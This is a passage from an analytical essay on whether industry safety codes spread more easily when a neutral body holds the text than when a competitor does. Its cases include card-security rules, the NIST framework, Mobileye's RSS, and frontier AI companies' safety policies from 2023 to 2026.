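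Insurance could give inspections similar force if premiums depended on the results. Suppose an insurer charges a plant 5 when inspectors approve of it and 9 when they don't, and the necessary repairs cost 3. The operator saves 1 by making the repairs, even if no regulator learns of the problem. By contrast, the informal insurance that Responsible Care offered protected careful and careless members equally.

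Nuclear operators also had less reason than most companies to distrust each other's rules, because there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them. If one plant's managers drafted a good procedure, another plant could adopt it without losing customers. The penalty *p* for using a rival's text, as defined in the earlier worked example, was probably close to zero. The institute's success is good evidence that outside enforcement can make an industry code work, but weak evidence that fierce competitors would accept each other's codes.

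In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, King similarly writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. On this view, who inspects companies and who can punish them matter more than who wrote the code.

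### Wide uptake or strict rules

A code's total effect depends on how many companies adopt it and how much each one changes:

total effect = number of adopters × average change per adopter.

SFI covers more than twice as much North American forest as the FSC did in 2019. On those figures, the FSC would do more good in total only if each hectare under its rules improved more than twice as much as a hectare under SFI's. Judge-Lord and colleagues' comparison makes it plausible that the ecological difference per hectare is large, but they didn't measure the forests, so we don't know whether it is large enough.

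The two codes also affect each other's uptake. Suppose that, of ten companies, three adopt a strict campaigners' code that improves each adopter's safety by 6, and five adopt a mild industry code that improves it by 2, for a total of 3 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 28. Whether the mild code helped depends on what its five adopters would have done without it. If only one of them would have joined the strict code, the total would have been 24, so the mild code helped. If two would have joined, the total would have been 30, so the mild code did harm even though it raised the number of companies with a code from five to eight.

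The FSC's strict forestry code probably helped to create the milder SFI code, since Judge-Lord and colleagues describe SFI as the industry's friendlier alternative to the FSC. If so, the FSC is partly responsible for any improvement on SFI land, although that improvement appears in the industry's statistics. People on opposite sides of the dispute told Kim and Carlton that environmentalists had fundamentally changed how timber companies did business by pushing for certification. A safety framework that few rivals adopt can influence them in the same way if it leads them to write their own.

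Mild codes can also become stricter after companies have joined. SFI started with an honor system and later added outside audits with public summaries, and Responsible Care began to require certification after 13 years. Companies that have advertised their membership may find it awkward to leave when the rules tighten. However, 10 companies left the timber association over SFI while its rules were still mild. Large members may sometimes welcome stricter rules, since these can raise their rivals' costs, but the members who would pay the most can vote against them.

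A code can be both strict and widely adopted if companies have a strong enough reason to join. Nuclear operators had such a reason because a regulator could shut down their plants. In the timber industry, retailers would accept either of two labels, and most American companies took the cheaper one. If Home Depot had insisted on the FSC's rules, more companies might have joined a code whose supporters they disliked, as long as there was enough certified wood for the retailer to meet its commitment.

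## Case histories from cybersecurity, child protection and automated driving

Home Depot accepted wood certified under either of two codes, but Visa and Mastercard could be stricter with shops because few could afford to refuse their cards. In the early 2000s each card company had its own rules for protecting card numbers, and a shop that took both cards had to follow both sets. The two companies merged their rules in December 2004 and handed them to a separate council in 2006.

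### Two card-security programs become one

Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004) has twelve requirements, such as installing a firewall and encrypting card data sent over public networks. Some of the detailed rules are exact, including a seven-character minimum for passwords and a one-month deadline for installing security patches after release. The standard brought Mastercard's program into line with Visa's, but it carries only Visa's copyright, so its formal issuer was a competitor of Mastercard.

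That did not deter the other networks. By January 2005, American Express, Discover, Diners Club and the Japanese network JCB also planned to support the standard, according to Credit Union Times' *Visa, MasterCard Team Up for More Secure Card Data* (2005). The standard did not get a neutral steward until twenty months later. A Visa executive said in the same article that "card data security is not a competitive issue", and a Mastercard executive called it a "noncompetitive issue" in SC Media's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection*.

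The networks could be relaxed about who wrote the rules because other companies paid for most of the safeguards. A shop had to buy the firewall, whichever network had written the rule. In terms of the earlier worked example, American Express's penalty *p* for accepting Visa's text was small, and a single set of rules made all the cards easier for shops to accept. The early support may also have been loose. A news report carried in ATM Marketplace's *Big five credit card companies form PCI security council* (2006) described the council's creation as the first time the five brands had agreed on one framework.

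The five networks founded the council on September 7, 2006. According to the founding announcement, PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), the council would maintain the standard while each network stayed responsible for its own compliance program. Merchants, banks and equipment makers could comment on drafts and elect a board of advisors. American Banker's *New PCI Standard Council to Add Clarity, Industry Input* reported that one executive from each network sat on the council itself, with American Express's executive as chair. The handover therefore protected each network from the others but gave merchants no control.

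### Neutral council or the threat of fines

Visa published the share of American merchants that had proved their compliance. *Retailers Not Exactly Where Visa Wants Them to Be* (Schuman, 2007) cites an analyst who said no other network released such figures. The largest merchants handle more than 6 million Visa transactions a year, and medium-sized ones handle 1 to 6 million.

| Date | Largest merchants | Medium-sized merchants |
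|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 12% | not published |
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| July 2007 | 40% | 33% |
| End of September 2007 | 65% | 43% |
| End of December 2007 | 77% | 62% |

The figures come from Schuman (2008), *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*; Business Travel News, *Merchants Accept Data Rules*; and a Visa announcement reproduced in insideARM's *Visa Reports PCI Compliance Grew*. Compliance among the largest merchants tripled during 2006, the year of the handover, but neutral stewardship may not explain the increase. Compliance had already risen to 18% by May, and two other things changed in September. The council's first act was to issue a new version of the standard, which officially let merchants use substitute safeguards where they could not follow the letter of a rule. Visa had also set September 30 as the deadline for banks to submit compliance plans for their largest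 merchants or pay a fine.

The 2007 compliance figures are easier to interpret because Visa gave the largest and medium-sized merchants different deadlines, while the council and the text stayed the same for both. In December 2006, Visa gave the largest merchants until September 30, 2007 and the medium-sized ones until December 31. In the months just before the first deadline, compliance rose by 25 percentage points among the largest merchants and 10 among the medium-sized. In the three months before the second deadline, it rose by 12 points among the largest and 19 among the medium-sized. Compliance in each group rose faster when its own deadline was close, as we would expect if merchants were responding to Visa's penalties.

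From October 2007 Visa fined a merchant's bank $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not complied. Banks also lost access to cheaper transaction rates if the merchants concerned were not compliant, according to insideARM's *Visa USA Pledges $20 Million in Incentives*. A network could also stop a merchant from taking its cards, which IAPP (2007), an association of privacy professionals, called "a virtual death sentence for many businesses". Visa credited the increase to its incentives, education and fines.

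The same standard and council also covered more than 6 million small merchants. Visa did not yet fine their banks monthly for missing a deadline, and a Visa vice president told Schuman, "We know that compliance is low." Small shops also have less money and expertise, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, but it does show how little a neutral council achieved on its own.

By 2011 the figure for the largest merchants was 97%, according to *PCI DSS, five years on*, an iTnews column that gave the position of Visa and the council. But staying compliant is harder than passing an assessment. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) found that 27.9% of organizations worldwide maintained full compliance, down 27.5 percentage points from 2016. Verizon's sample differs from Visa's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

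Merchants never accepted that the council was neutral. In 2016 the American National Retail Federation asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate it on antitrust grounds (Fortune, 2016). The federation complained that the council met none of the government's principles for voluntary standards bodies, and that the networks were using it to favor their own technology. Birch had the same suspicion about Alder's sensors, but the retailers had followed the council's rules for a decade despite disliking the council.

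### A government framework for everyone

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was neutral toward the companies it wrote for. It is an American agency that sets measurement standards and cannot regulate companies. In February 2013, President Obama ordered it to develop a voluntary framework for protecting essential services, such as power and banking, from cyberattacks. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* explains that the government chose it as an unbiased source with a record of working with industry.

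NIST had one year from the president's order to produce the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. It first asked companies which standards they already used and received more than 270 responses. It then held five workshops, publishing successively fuller drafts between them, and took comments on a near-final text for 45 days. Participants said what was working, where they needed guidance and which topics NIST should leave out. The agency counted over 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments, and published the framework on the day of the deadline, February 12, 2014.

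The Internet Engineering Task Force took more than twice as long to produce an average standard as NIST took to produce its framework. NIST had a deadline, and it could avoid most of the fights that slow down a committee of competitors because it did not have to choose one existing standard over another. The framework lists 108 outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, it refers readers to existing standards that describe how to achieve it. A company that already follows one of those standards can keep using it. Companies also write their own "profiles" of the outcomes they achieve now and those they are aiming for, so the framework sets no minimum that a weak company would fail.

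This makes the framework easy to accept, but it also makes it hard to define what counts as adoption. In Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016), 70% of security professionals called the framework an industry best practice, but 64% of those whose organizations used it applied only some of its controls. Over half of current and future users thought following it fully would take a large investment. Tenable, which sells software for following the framework, paid for the survey of 338 respondents, all in the United States.

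The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for something better. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), it found that the agencies responsible for 16 essential sectors had determined adoption in only three of them. For nine sectors they had not even started. Most of the partial figures are high:

| Who answered | Reported use of the framework | Main weakness |
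|---|---|---|
| 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses, 2019 | 63% | At most 40 respondents from any of the sectors, each of which has thousands of businesses |
| Cybersecurity experts at energy companies | 71% | The Department of Energy sent the poll to only 145 people at 77 companies |
| 264 water utilities eligible for a free assessment | 55% | Utilities volunteered |

Companies that answer a survey about a security framework are probably more interested in security than those that ignore it. The Department of Agriculture surveyed about 350 organizations in the food sector and got too few answers to use. NIST's count of about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021 is even weaker evidence of adoption, since a person can download a document and never open it.

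The water utilities provide some evidence of changed conduct. The 146 that took part went from carrying out 38% of the recommended activities to 50% over two follow-up assessments. They also received free help from the Environmental Protection Agency during that time, and GAO had no comparison group of utilities that went without it.

Parts of the government then made the framework less voluntary. A presidential order made it mandatory for federal agencies in 2017. A year later, officials rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they had not adopted elements of it. The Department of Defense required contractors to follow a related NIST document, and by June 2020 about 95% of the relevant contracts included that requirement, but the department's inspector general had found that it did not consistently check whether contractors complied. Several states give companies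 that follow a recognized framework a legal defense after a data breach. The law firm ZwillGen noted that, under Ohio's version, a company may struggle to prove it follows NIST's framework, which has no standard certification process.

Treasury officials told GAO that financial companies are unlikely to adopt the framework unless their regulators require it. If so, a neutral author and a year of consultation were not enough to persuade the companies with the most experience of security rules. No bank or software company published the same text, so we don't know how financial companies would have responded if one had. The NIST case shows that a neutral body can write a widely respected framework quickly, but not how much its neutrality helped.

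### A catalogue of attacks and a company's chain

Two descriptions of how hackers work come closer to a comparison of authors. Lockheed Martin, a defense company, published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011. It divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim, and defenders can stop the attack at any stage. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the American government, opened its ATT&CK catalogue to the public in 2015. ATT&CK lists and numbers hundreds of specific techniques that attackers have used, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory.

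Competing security companies now label alerts in their products with numbers from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE sells no security software. Companies might have been less willing to build the catalogue into their products if it had come from a competitor, especially if that competitor decided which techniques to include. MITRE also needs companies' reports of attacks to keep the catalogue current, and companies might hesitate to give those reports to a rival.

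But the Kill Chain and ATT&CK serve different purposes. The Kill Chain's seven stages are enough to explain an attack to a board of directors, whereas an engineer writing a detection rule needs to know the specific technique. ATT&CK's shared technique numbers also benefit from the network effect that helped Anthropic's protocol spread. And security companies and their customers used the Kill Chain's stages widely, even though Lockheed Martin sold cybersecurity services and had trademarked the name. This history is consistent with neutrality having helped ATT&CK, but also with ATT&CK simply being more useful for building products.

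### PhotoDNA and a nonprofit with something to add

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. The software converts a picture into a numerical signature that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or alters its colors. A company can detect copies of known images of child sexual abuse by comparing their signatures with those of uploaded images, without anyone looking at the uploads.

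In December 2009, Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse images. Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter in 2013. Google had used its own matching system since 2008 and adopted PhotoDNA after Facebook did.

Microsoft donated the software before any of these competitors adopted it, so their adoption can't be compared with a period when Microsoft alone controlled it. Even after the donation, Twitter took more than three years to adopt the technology, although it was free, came through a respected charity, and addressed a harm that no company wanted to be associated with. American law requires companies to report abuse images that they find but not to search for them, and searching meant processing every upload and dealing with whatever they found.

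Besides its neutral name, the center contributed a collection of known abuse images, which an ordinary company could not lawfully assemble. PhotoDNA needs signatures made from such images to find matches, so a rival adopting it was joining the center's system as much as using Microsoft's invention. The handover was only partial, because Microsoft continued to own and license the technology. A nonprofit that only hosted an AI company's safety framework would contribute much less.

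### Google's framework in a coalition of competitors

Google published its Secure AI Framework, a set of principles for protecting AI systems from attack, in June 2023. In July 2024 it helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which operates under the standards body OASIS Open. The other founding members included Google's AI rivals Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 Google gave the coalition the framework's data, including its map of AI security risks.

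Google therefore controlled the framework alone for more than two years, and competitors joined the coalition over a year before the donation. We can infer from their membership that they were willing to take part in a group Google had helped to set up, but not that any of them has changed its security practices to follow Google's framework. Joining also gave them a say in later documents, which a company might want most if it disagreed with Google's. The PyTorch transfer left a public record of who contributed code, but finding out whether this donation led competitors to adopt the framework would require comparing their security procedures before and after September 2025.

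### A safety formula that a rival rewrote

Mobileye, an Israeli company owned by Intel, sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In 2017 it published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for when a self-driving car is behaving safely, and invited the rest of the industry to use it. One rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

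Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* is the front car's. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its hardest, *B*. The rear car keeps accelerating at up to *a* during its response time, *ρ*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car covers before stopping.

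Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 meters per second squared. The rear car needs about 65 meters to stop and the front car 25, so the gap must be at least 40 meters. If we assume that the front car can brake at no more than 6 meters per second squared, it needs 33 meters to stop and the required gap falls to 32. Competitors could accept the formula, which is mostly school physics, and still disagree about which values to use. A company that assumes gentler braking can leave shorter gaps, which will make its cars seem less timid to passengers, but they may not stop in time if the car in front brakes harder than assumed.

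The Chinese company Baidu announced in 2018 that it would use RSS in its self-driving project, and the French parts maker Valeo joined in 2019. Baidu was also buying Mobileye's camera technology, and Valeo built products around Mobileye's chips, so both had business reasons to want Mobileye's approach to succeed.

Nvidia, which competes with Mobileye in computers for self-driving cars, did not adopt RSS. In March 2019 it announced its own model, the Safety Force Field, which calculates the space each vehicle would sweep through during a safe stop and keeps a car from acting in a way that would make those spaces overlap. Nvidia presented the model as its own work, but within days Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS under new terminology.

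Companies with complementary products adopted the framework under its own name and, if Shashua was right, the direct rival took its content without the name. The economic models predict this pattern when companies are reluctant to credit a competitor. But two teams that start from the laws of motion and independently work out how to avoid a crash will also arrive at similar equations. Either way, Nvidia's cars would keep a calculated safe distance and Mobileye would get no credit.

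The dispute did not prevent a common standard. The engineering association IEEE set up a working group, chaired by an Intel engineer, whose members included other developers of self-driving cars, such as Waymo. IEEE 2846 was published in 2022, nearly five years after RSS first appeared. The standard lists the kinds of behavior by other road users that any safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It leaves the values of those assumptions to others and doesn't require a particular model, so a company can comply by using RSS, the Safety Force Field or something else.

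The neutral body therefore got agreement by requiring less. Two companies could both comply with IEEE 2846 while one left a gap of 40 meters and the other 32. The agreed list is still of some use because a regulator can ask both companies for the same assumptions and see which is taking the greater risk. Mobileye had wanted the industry to adopt its whole model, but it got a standard built around one part of the problem.

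### Hacker groups with several names

Security companies have never agreed on what to call the hackers they track. The Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is Cozy Bear to CrowdStrike and APT29 to Google's Mandiant. A customer who reads several companies' warnings may not realize that they concern the same attacker.

In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which compete to sell security software, published a mapping between the names they use for hacking groups and said they had matched more than 80 groups. Both kept their own names and did not try to create a single naming standard. Google and Palo Alto Networks, another competitor, were also to contribute.

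Security companies' names for hacking groups are good advertising. A company that first describes a group gets its name for the group into the headlines, and using a rival's name would give the rival that credit. Shared names also face a technical obstacle that a neutral author could not remove. Each company sees only the attacks on its own customers and groups them on that evidence, so one company's group may overlap with two of another's. Even if a committee required every company to use the name "Cozy Bear", the companies would still disagree about which attacks Cozy Bear had carried out.

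Translating between names avoids both problems, and mutual recognition of each other's rules might do the same for safety frameworks. Translation works for names because a name doesn't commit a company to doing anything. Matching "four meters" in Alder's procedure with "a safe distance" in Birch's would help a reader find the corresponding rule in each document, but it wouldn't make a child in the robot's path any safer.

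### What choosing famous cases hides

The move from RSS to IEEE 2846 is the clearest evidence that neutral authorship helps adoption. A direct rival declined the company's version, and the industry then agreed on an independent one, though it had to agree on less. ATT&CK is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The best evidence against it comes from the card networks, where competitors backed a text with Visa's name on it before a council existed. PhotoDNA, the Secure AI Framework and NIST's framework all lack the comparison needed to settle the question.

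Counting cases for and against would be a mistake, because people remember standards that succeeded. Suppose that companies write 100 safety frameworks and that rivals adopt 20 of them, regardless of who controls the text. Because rivals who use a framework ask for a say in it, the companies hand 10 of those 20 to neutral bodies, but only 8 of the other 80. The success rate is then 56% for neutral bodies (10 of 18) and 12% for the original companies (10 of 82). Neutral bodies look more than four times as successful, even though the handovers in this example had no effect on adoption.

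A historian who knew only the 20 famous successes would make a different error. Half of them would be under neutral control, so the historian might conclude that control made no difference. That would be correct, but the evidence wouldn't support it, because even if handovers did help, the historian would lack the failures needed to show it.

The dates help somewhat, because a handover can't have caused adoption that came before it. The card networks' early support for Visa's text is therefore more informative than the 97% compliance of 2011. A better set of cases would include every framework that companies offered to a standards body or nonprofit in a given year, even those the organization rejected and those no competitor ever used.

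## How frontier AI safety policies spread from 2023 to 2026

Twenty AI companies have promised to publish a frontier AI safety policy, and the nonprofit evaluator METR has recorded which of them did. Its list includes the companies that didn't publish one, which a collection of famous cases would leave out. We also know roughly when each policy appeared, so we can compare the influence of a rival's example, a nonprofit's proposal, a government's request and a summit deadline.

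### The first policy and the idea behind it

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A level 2 model might give instructions for building a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no better than a search engine's. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Each higher level required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would have to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready.

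Anthropic issued the first full policy, but the framework came from a nonprofit, ARC Evals, which later renamed itself METR. Anthropic's announcement thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. About a week later, ARC Evals published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which argued that a good policy needs limits on dangerous abilities, protections against them, tests that give early warning, a plan to pause if protections fall short, and some way for outsiders to check compliance. ARC Evals credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund.

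A government version followed within weeks. That September, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park in November. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all replied by October 27. The government published its own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the same day. Its section on "responsible capability scaling" advised companies to set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards for each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

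The companies replied quickly, but their replies often lacked substance. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, judged that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, though some were much better than others. It also criticized the government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

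By the end of October 2023, a company could take the same basic idea from a competitor, a nonprofit or a government. Only Anthropic had written a finished policy. No other company adopted its text as its own, and none adopted the nonprofit or government versions. Those versions were outlines, however, and the British government called its guide a "potential menu", so a company using one would have had to write most of the policy itself.

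### Twelve policies and a deadline

Companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. The last column of the table shows how many of the nine common elements in METR's comparison each policy contained in December 2025. These elements include capability thresholds and conditions for halting release.

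| Company | Policy | First version | Nearby event | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | British request, same month | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Seoul summit, a week later | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Paris deadline | 8 |
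| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Paris deadline | 4 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | Paris deadline | 6 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 9 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 9 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 9 |
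| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 7 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 5 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Seoul commitments | 5 |

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a frontier safety framework as promised, three before the commitments and nine afterwards. xAI's draft, dated February 20, came after the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

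The pace suggests the deadline mattered a great deal. Two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months before Seoul, and nine more published policies in the ten months after it. METR counted twelve policies in March 2025 and the same number in December. If Anthropic's example had been the main influence throughout, we might expect more companies to have joined after the deadline. But the remaining eight may have been the least willing to publish, whatever other companies did.

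Google DeepMind also timed its frameworks around summits. It released the first the week before the Seoul summit (Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*) and the second the week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI's policy is the only early one that didn't appear just before a summit, and the company had told the British government that it was developing one.

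OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among Anthropic's closest competitors, yet they were the first to follow it in publishing a safety framework. If companies resist a framework mainly because a direct rival published it first, these two should have been among the slowest. They may have moved early because they were building the most advanced models and had the most staff working on the risks these frameworks cover.

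The nine later policies adopted much of the template, averaging 6.9 of its nine elements. Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine, while Cohere included four. The three earliest policies also included all nine, partly because METR based its list on what they had in common. As with the forestry codes, counting the topics a policy covers doesn't measure its strictness.

METR's counts for four elements rose between March and December 2025, but some of the increase seems to come from METR classifying the same texts differently rather than from rivals converging. The increases came from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, and METR lists a revised policy only for xAI.

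### Whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic

The three earliest policies have the same purpose but different structures. This table compares the policy Anthropic announced in September 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a rating | The whole model, by AI Safety Level | Each of four risks, from low to critical | Particular abilities in four areas |
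| Main risks | Catastrophic misuse and autonomous action | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biological attacks, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| Condition for release | At level 3, expert testers must find no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | Medium risk or lower after safeguards | Appropriate safeguards for each dangerous ability |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training | Stop advancing a model's abilities if risk is critical | Put work on hold or add measures such as more precise tests |
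| Who has authority | Board approves changes to the policy | Chief executive decides and the board can overrule | Names no decision-maker |
| Credit for the idea | ARC Evals | "Other organizations", with a link to ARC Evals | Thanks METR, with links to the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI |

If a new model could help an amateur make a known pathogen, Anthropic would place it at level 3 and apply that level's safeguards. OpenAI would score the model's biological risk as high, tighten security, and release it only if safeguards brought the score down to medium. Google DeepMind would conclude that the model had reached a "critical capability level" and draw up a response plan. All three companies would delay release until they had better safeguards, but each would follow a different procedure to reach that decision.

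The details differ more than we would expect if OpenAI or Google had simply rewritten Anthropic's document. OpenAI planned to test a model again whenever its effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, more than doubled. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses a fourfold increase. Under these rules, if effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test about six times, Anthropic about three times and Google about twice. OpenAI also added a category for persuasion, a process for finding unknown risks, and yearly safety drills.

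The features the three frameworks share are close to ARC Evals' list of components, so OpenAI and Google could have reached the same structure without using Anthropic's text. People noticed the resemblance at the time. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced OpenAI's document as a responsible scaling policy under another name.

Some similarities suggest that ideas moved in both directions between Anthropic and OpenAI. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic judged the danger of a model's help against what someone could find in "search engines or textbooks", and OpenAI used the same comparison three months later. But OpenAI's 2023 text also set a threshold for helping anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Anthropic included a similar threshold, which mentions undergraduate science degrees, only in a later version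 of its policy. If one company copied this clause from the other, it may have been Anthropic.

Later revisions are equally hard to explain as rivals following one leader. By December 2025 OpenAI had stopped tracking radiological and nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped them from its policy too, without giving a reason. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, while Google added a category for harmful manipulation.

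OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave more prominent credit to the nonprofit METR, formerly ARC Evals, than to Anthropic. OpenAI recognized "other organizations" for publishing responsible scaling policies, but linked to ARC Evals' page. Google thanked METR by name for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. Google DeepMind (2024) presented its framework as following that approach. This fits the economists' prediction that companies will use a rival's idea but avoid crediting the rival.

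However, METR had developed the idea, so crediting it was accurate. Anthropic also credited METR in its own policy, although it had no competitor to avoid naming. Google did link to both rivals' policies, and Google DeepMind kept the links in the September 2025 version. OpenAI had another reason to choose a new name. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the change because he and many others thought "Responsible Scaling Policy" was inaccurate. A company might reject that name for suggesting that its scaling was already responsible, even if a nonprofit had coined it.

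### Anthropic's claim to have influenced its rivals

In 2023, Anthropic hoped competitors would follow it in a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. In February 2026, it concluded that its policy had encouraged others to adopt "somewhat similar standards", pointing to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks (Anthropic, 2026). It added that some companies had also introduced classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, to prevent their models from helping with biological weapons.

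The order of events fits this claim, but also other explanations. Britain asked for safety policies in the same month that Anthropic published its own, so their effects can't be told apart by date. ARC Evals was already consulting several parties about the idea, and it later advised Google. All three companies had also made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, which gave them a reason to write down how they tested their models.

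Anthropic's rivals had some of their own work under way soon after its announcement. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* described a new team that would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". That month, Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that it was exploring a scheme that would sort models into risk categories and recommend safeguards for each. The scheme resembled the framework Google published seven months later. A month is enough time to react to a competitor's announcement but rather short for designing such a scheme from nothing, so the two companies may have started before Anthropic published, or developed their ideas in the same discussions.

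Williams and Freund give Anthropic more credit, writing that many companies modeled their frameworks on its policy, although they don't trace particular clauses from one document to another. Anthropic probably sped up adoption, because ARC Evals had only a proposal and Anthropic showed that a commercial developer would commit to it. But a company could learn this from Anthropic and still take most of its framework's content from METR.

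We can get better evidence of Anthropic's influence on its rivals by watching how they respond when it changes its policy. The 2026 version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and turned some of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also hoped that competitors would copy two additions: regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and a public list of safety goals.

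If rivals now drop their own promises to pause and cite Anthropic, that would be stronger evidence of influence than similarly structured frameworks were in 2023. If they don't cite it, they may just be responding to the same commercial pressure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates version 3.1 of its framework to April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change. The timing alone doesn't show that Google was reacting to Anthropic, since Google had also revised its framework twice in 2025.

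Eleven other companies had published frameworks by the time Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic still justified the change by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down for safeguards that competitors hadn't adopted. It would have had much less reason to worry if those frameworks had reliably committed rivals to equally demanding safeguards. Similar policies had spread without giving companies the assurance about their rivals that makes a difficult promise easier to keep.

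### When companies rewrite their own promises

Anthropic's policy changed its conduct in at least one important area. To meet its level 3 standard, the company developed better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy prompted this work. We have only the company's word for that, but a promise that required new engineering is better evidence of substantive adoption than a promise to continue existing practice.

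Other promises changed before their deadlines. In 2023, Anthropic committed to writing its level 4 measures before it reached level 3. When it activated the level 3 safeguards, its policy still left most of level 4 undefined. By then it had moved the deadline, committing instead to describe the level 4 safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. Someone who checked Anthropic's conduct only against the latest version of the policy would have missed this change.

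By mid-2026, METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including the current one. A competitor that had adopted the first version would have had to decide eight times whether to follow Anthropic's amendments, which may partly explain why every company wrote its own policy. Having a separate policy also left each company free to weaken its rules without asking anyone else.

Cost seems to affect whether companies keep a promise more than who wrote it does. Securing model weights is expensive, and the study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found the weakest compliance in that area. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to a security standard that would protect its weights from theft by states, and recommended the standard for the industry instead. Anthropic had written that commitment itself, so dislike of a rival's idea can't explain the withdrawal.

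Companies that published early did not always do more to carry out their policies. Meta published later than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but according to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Meta and Anthropic had substantially implemented their policies, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not.

### The European code as a neutral alternative

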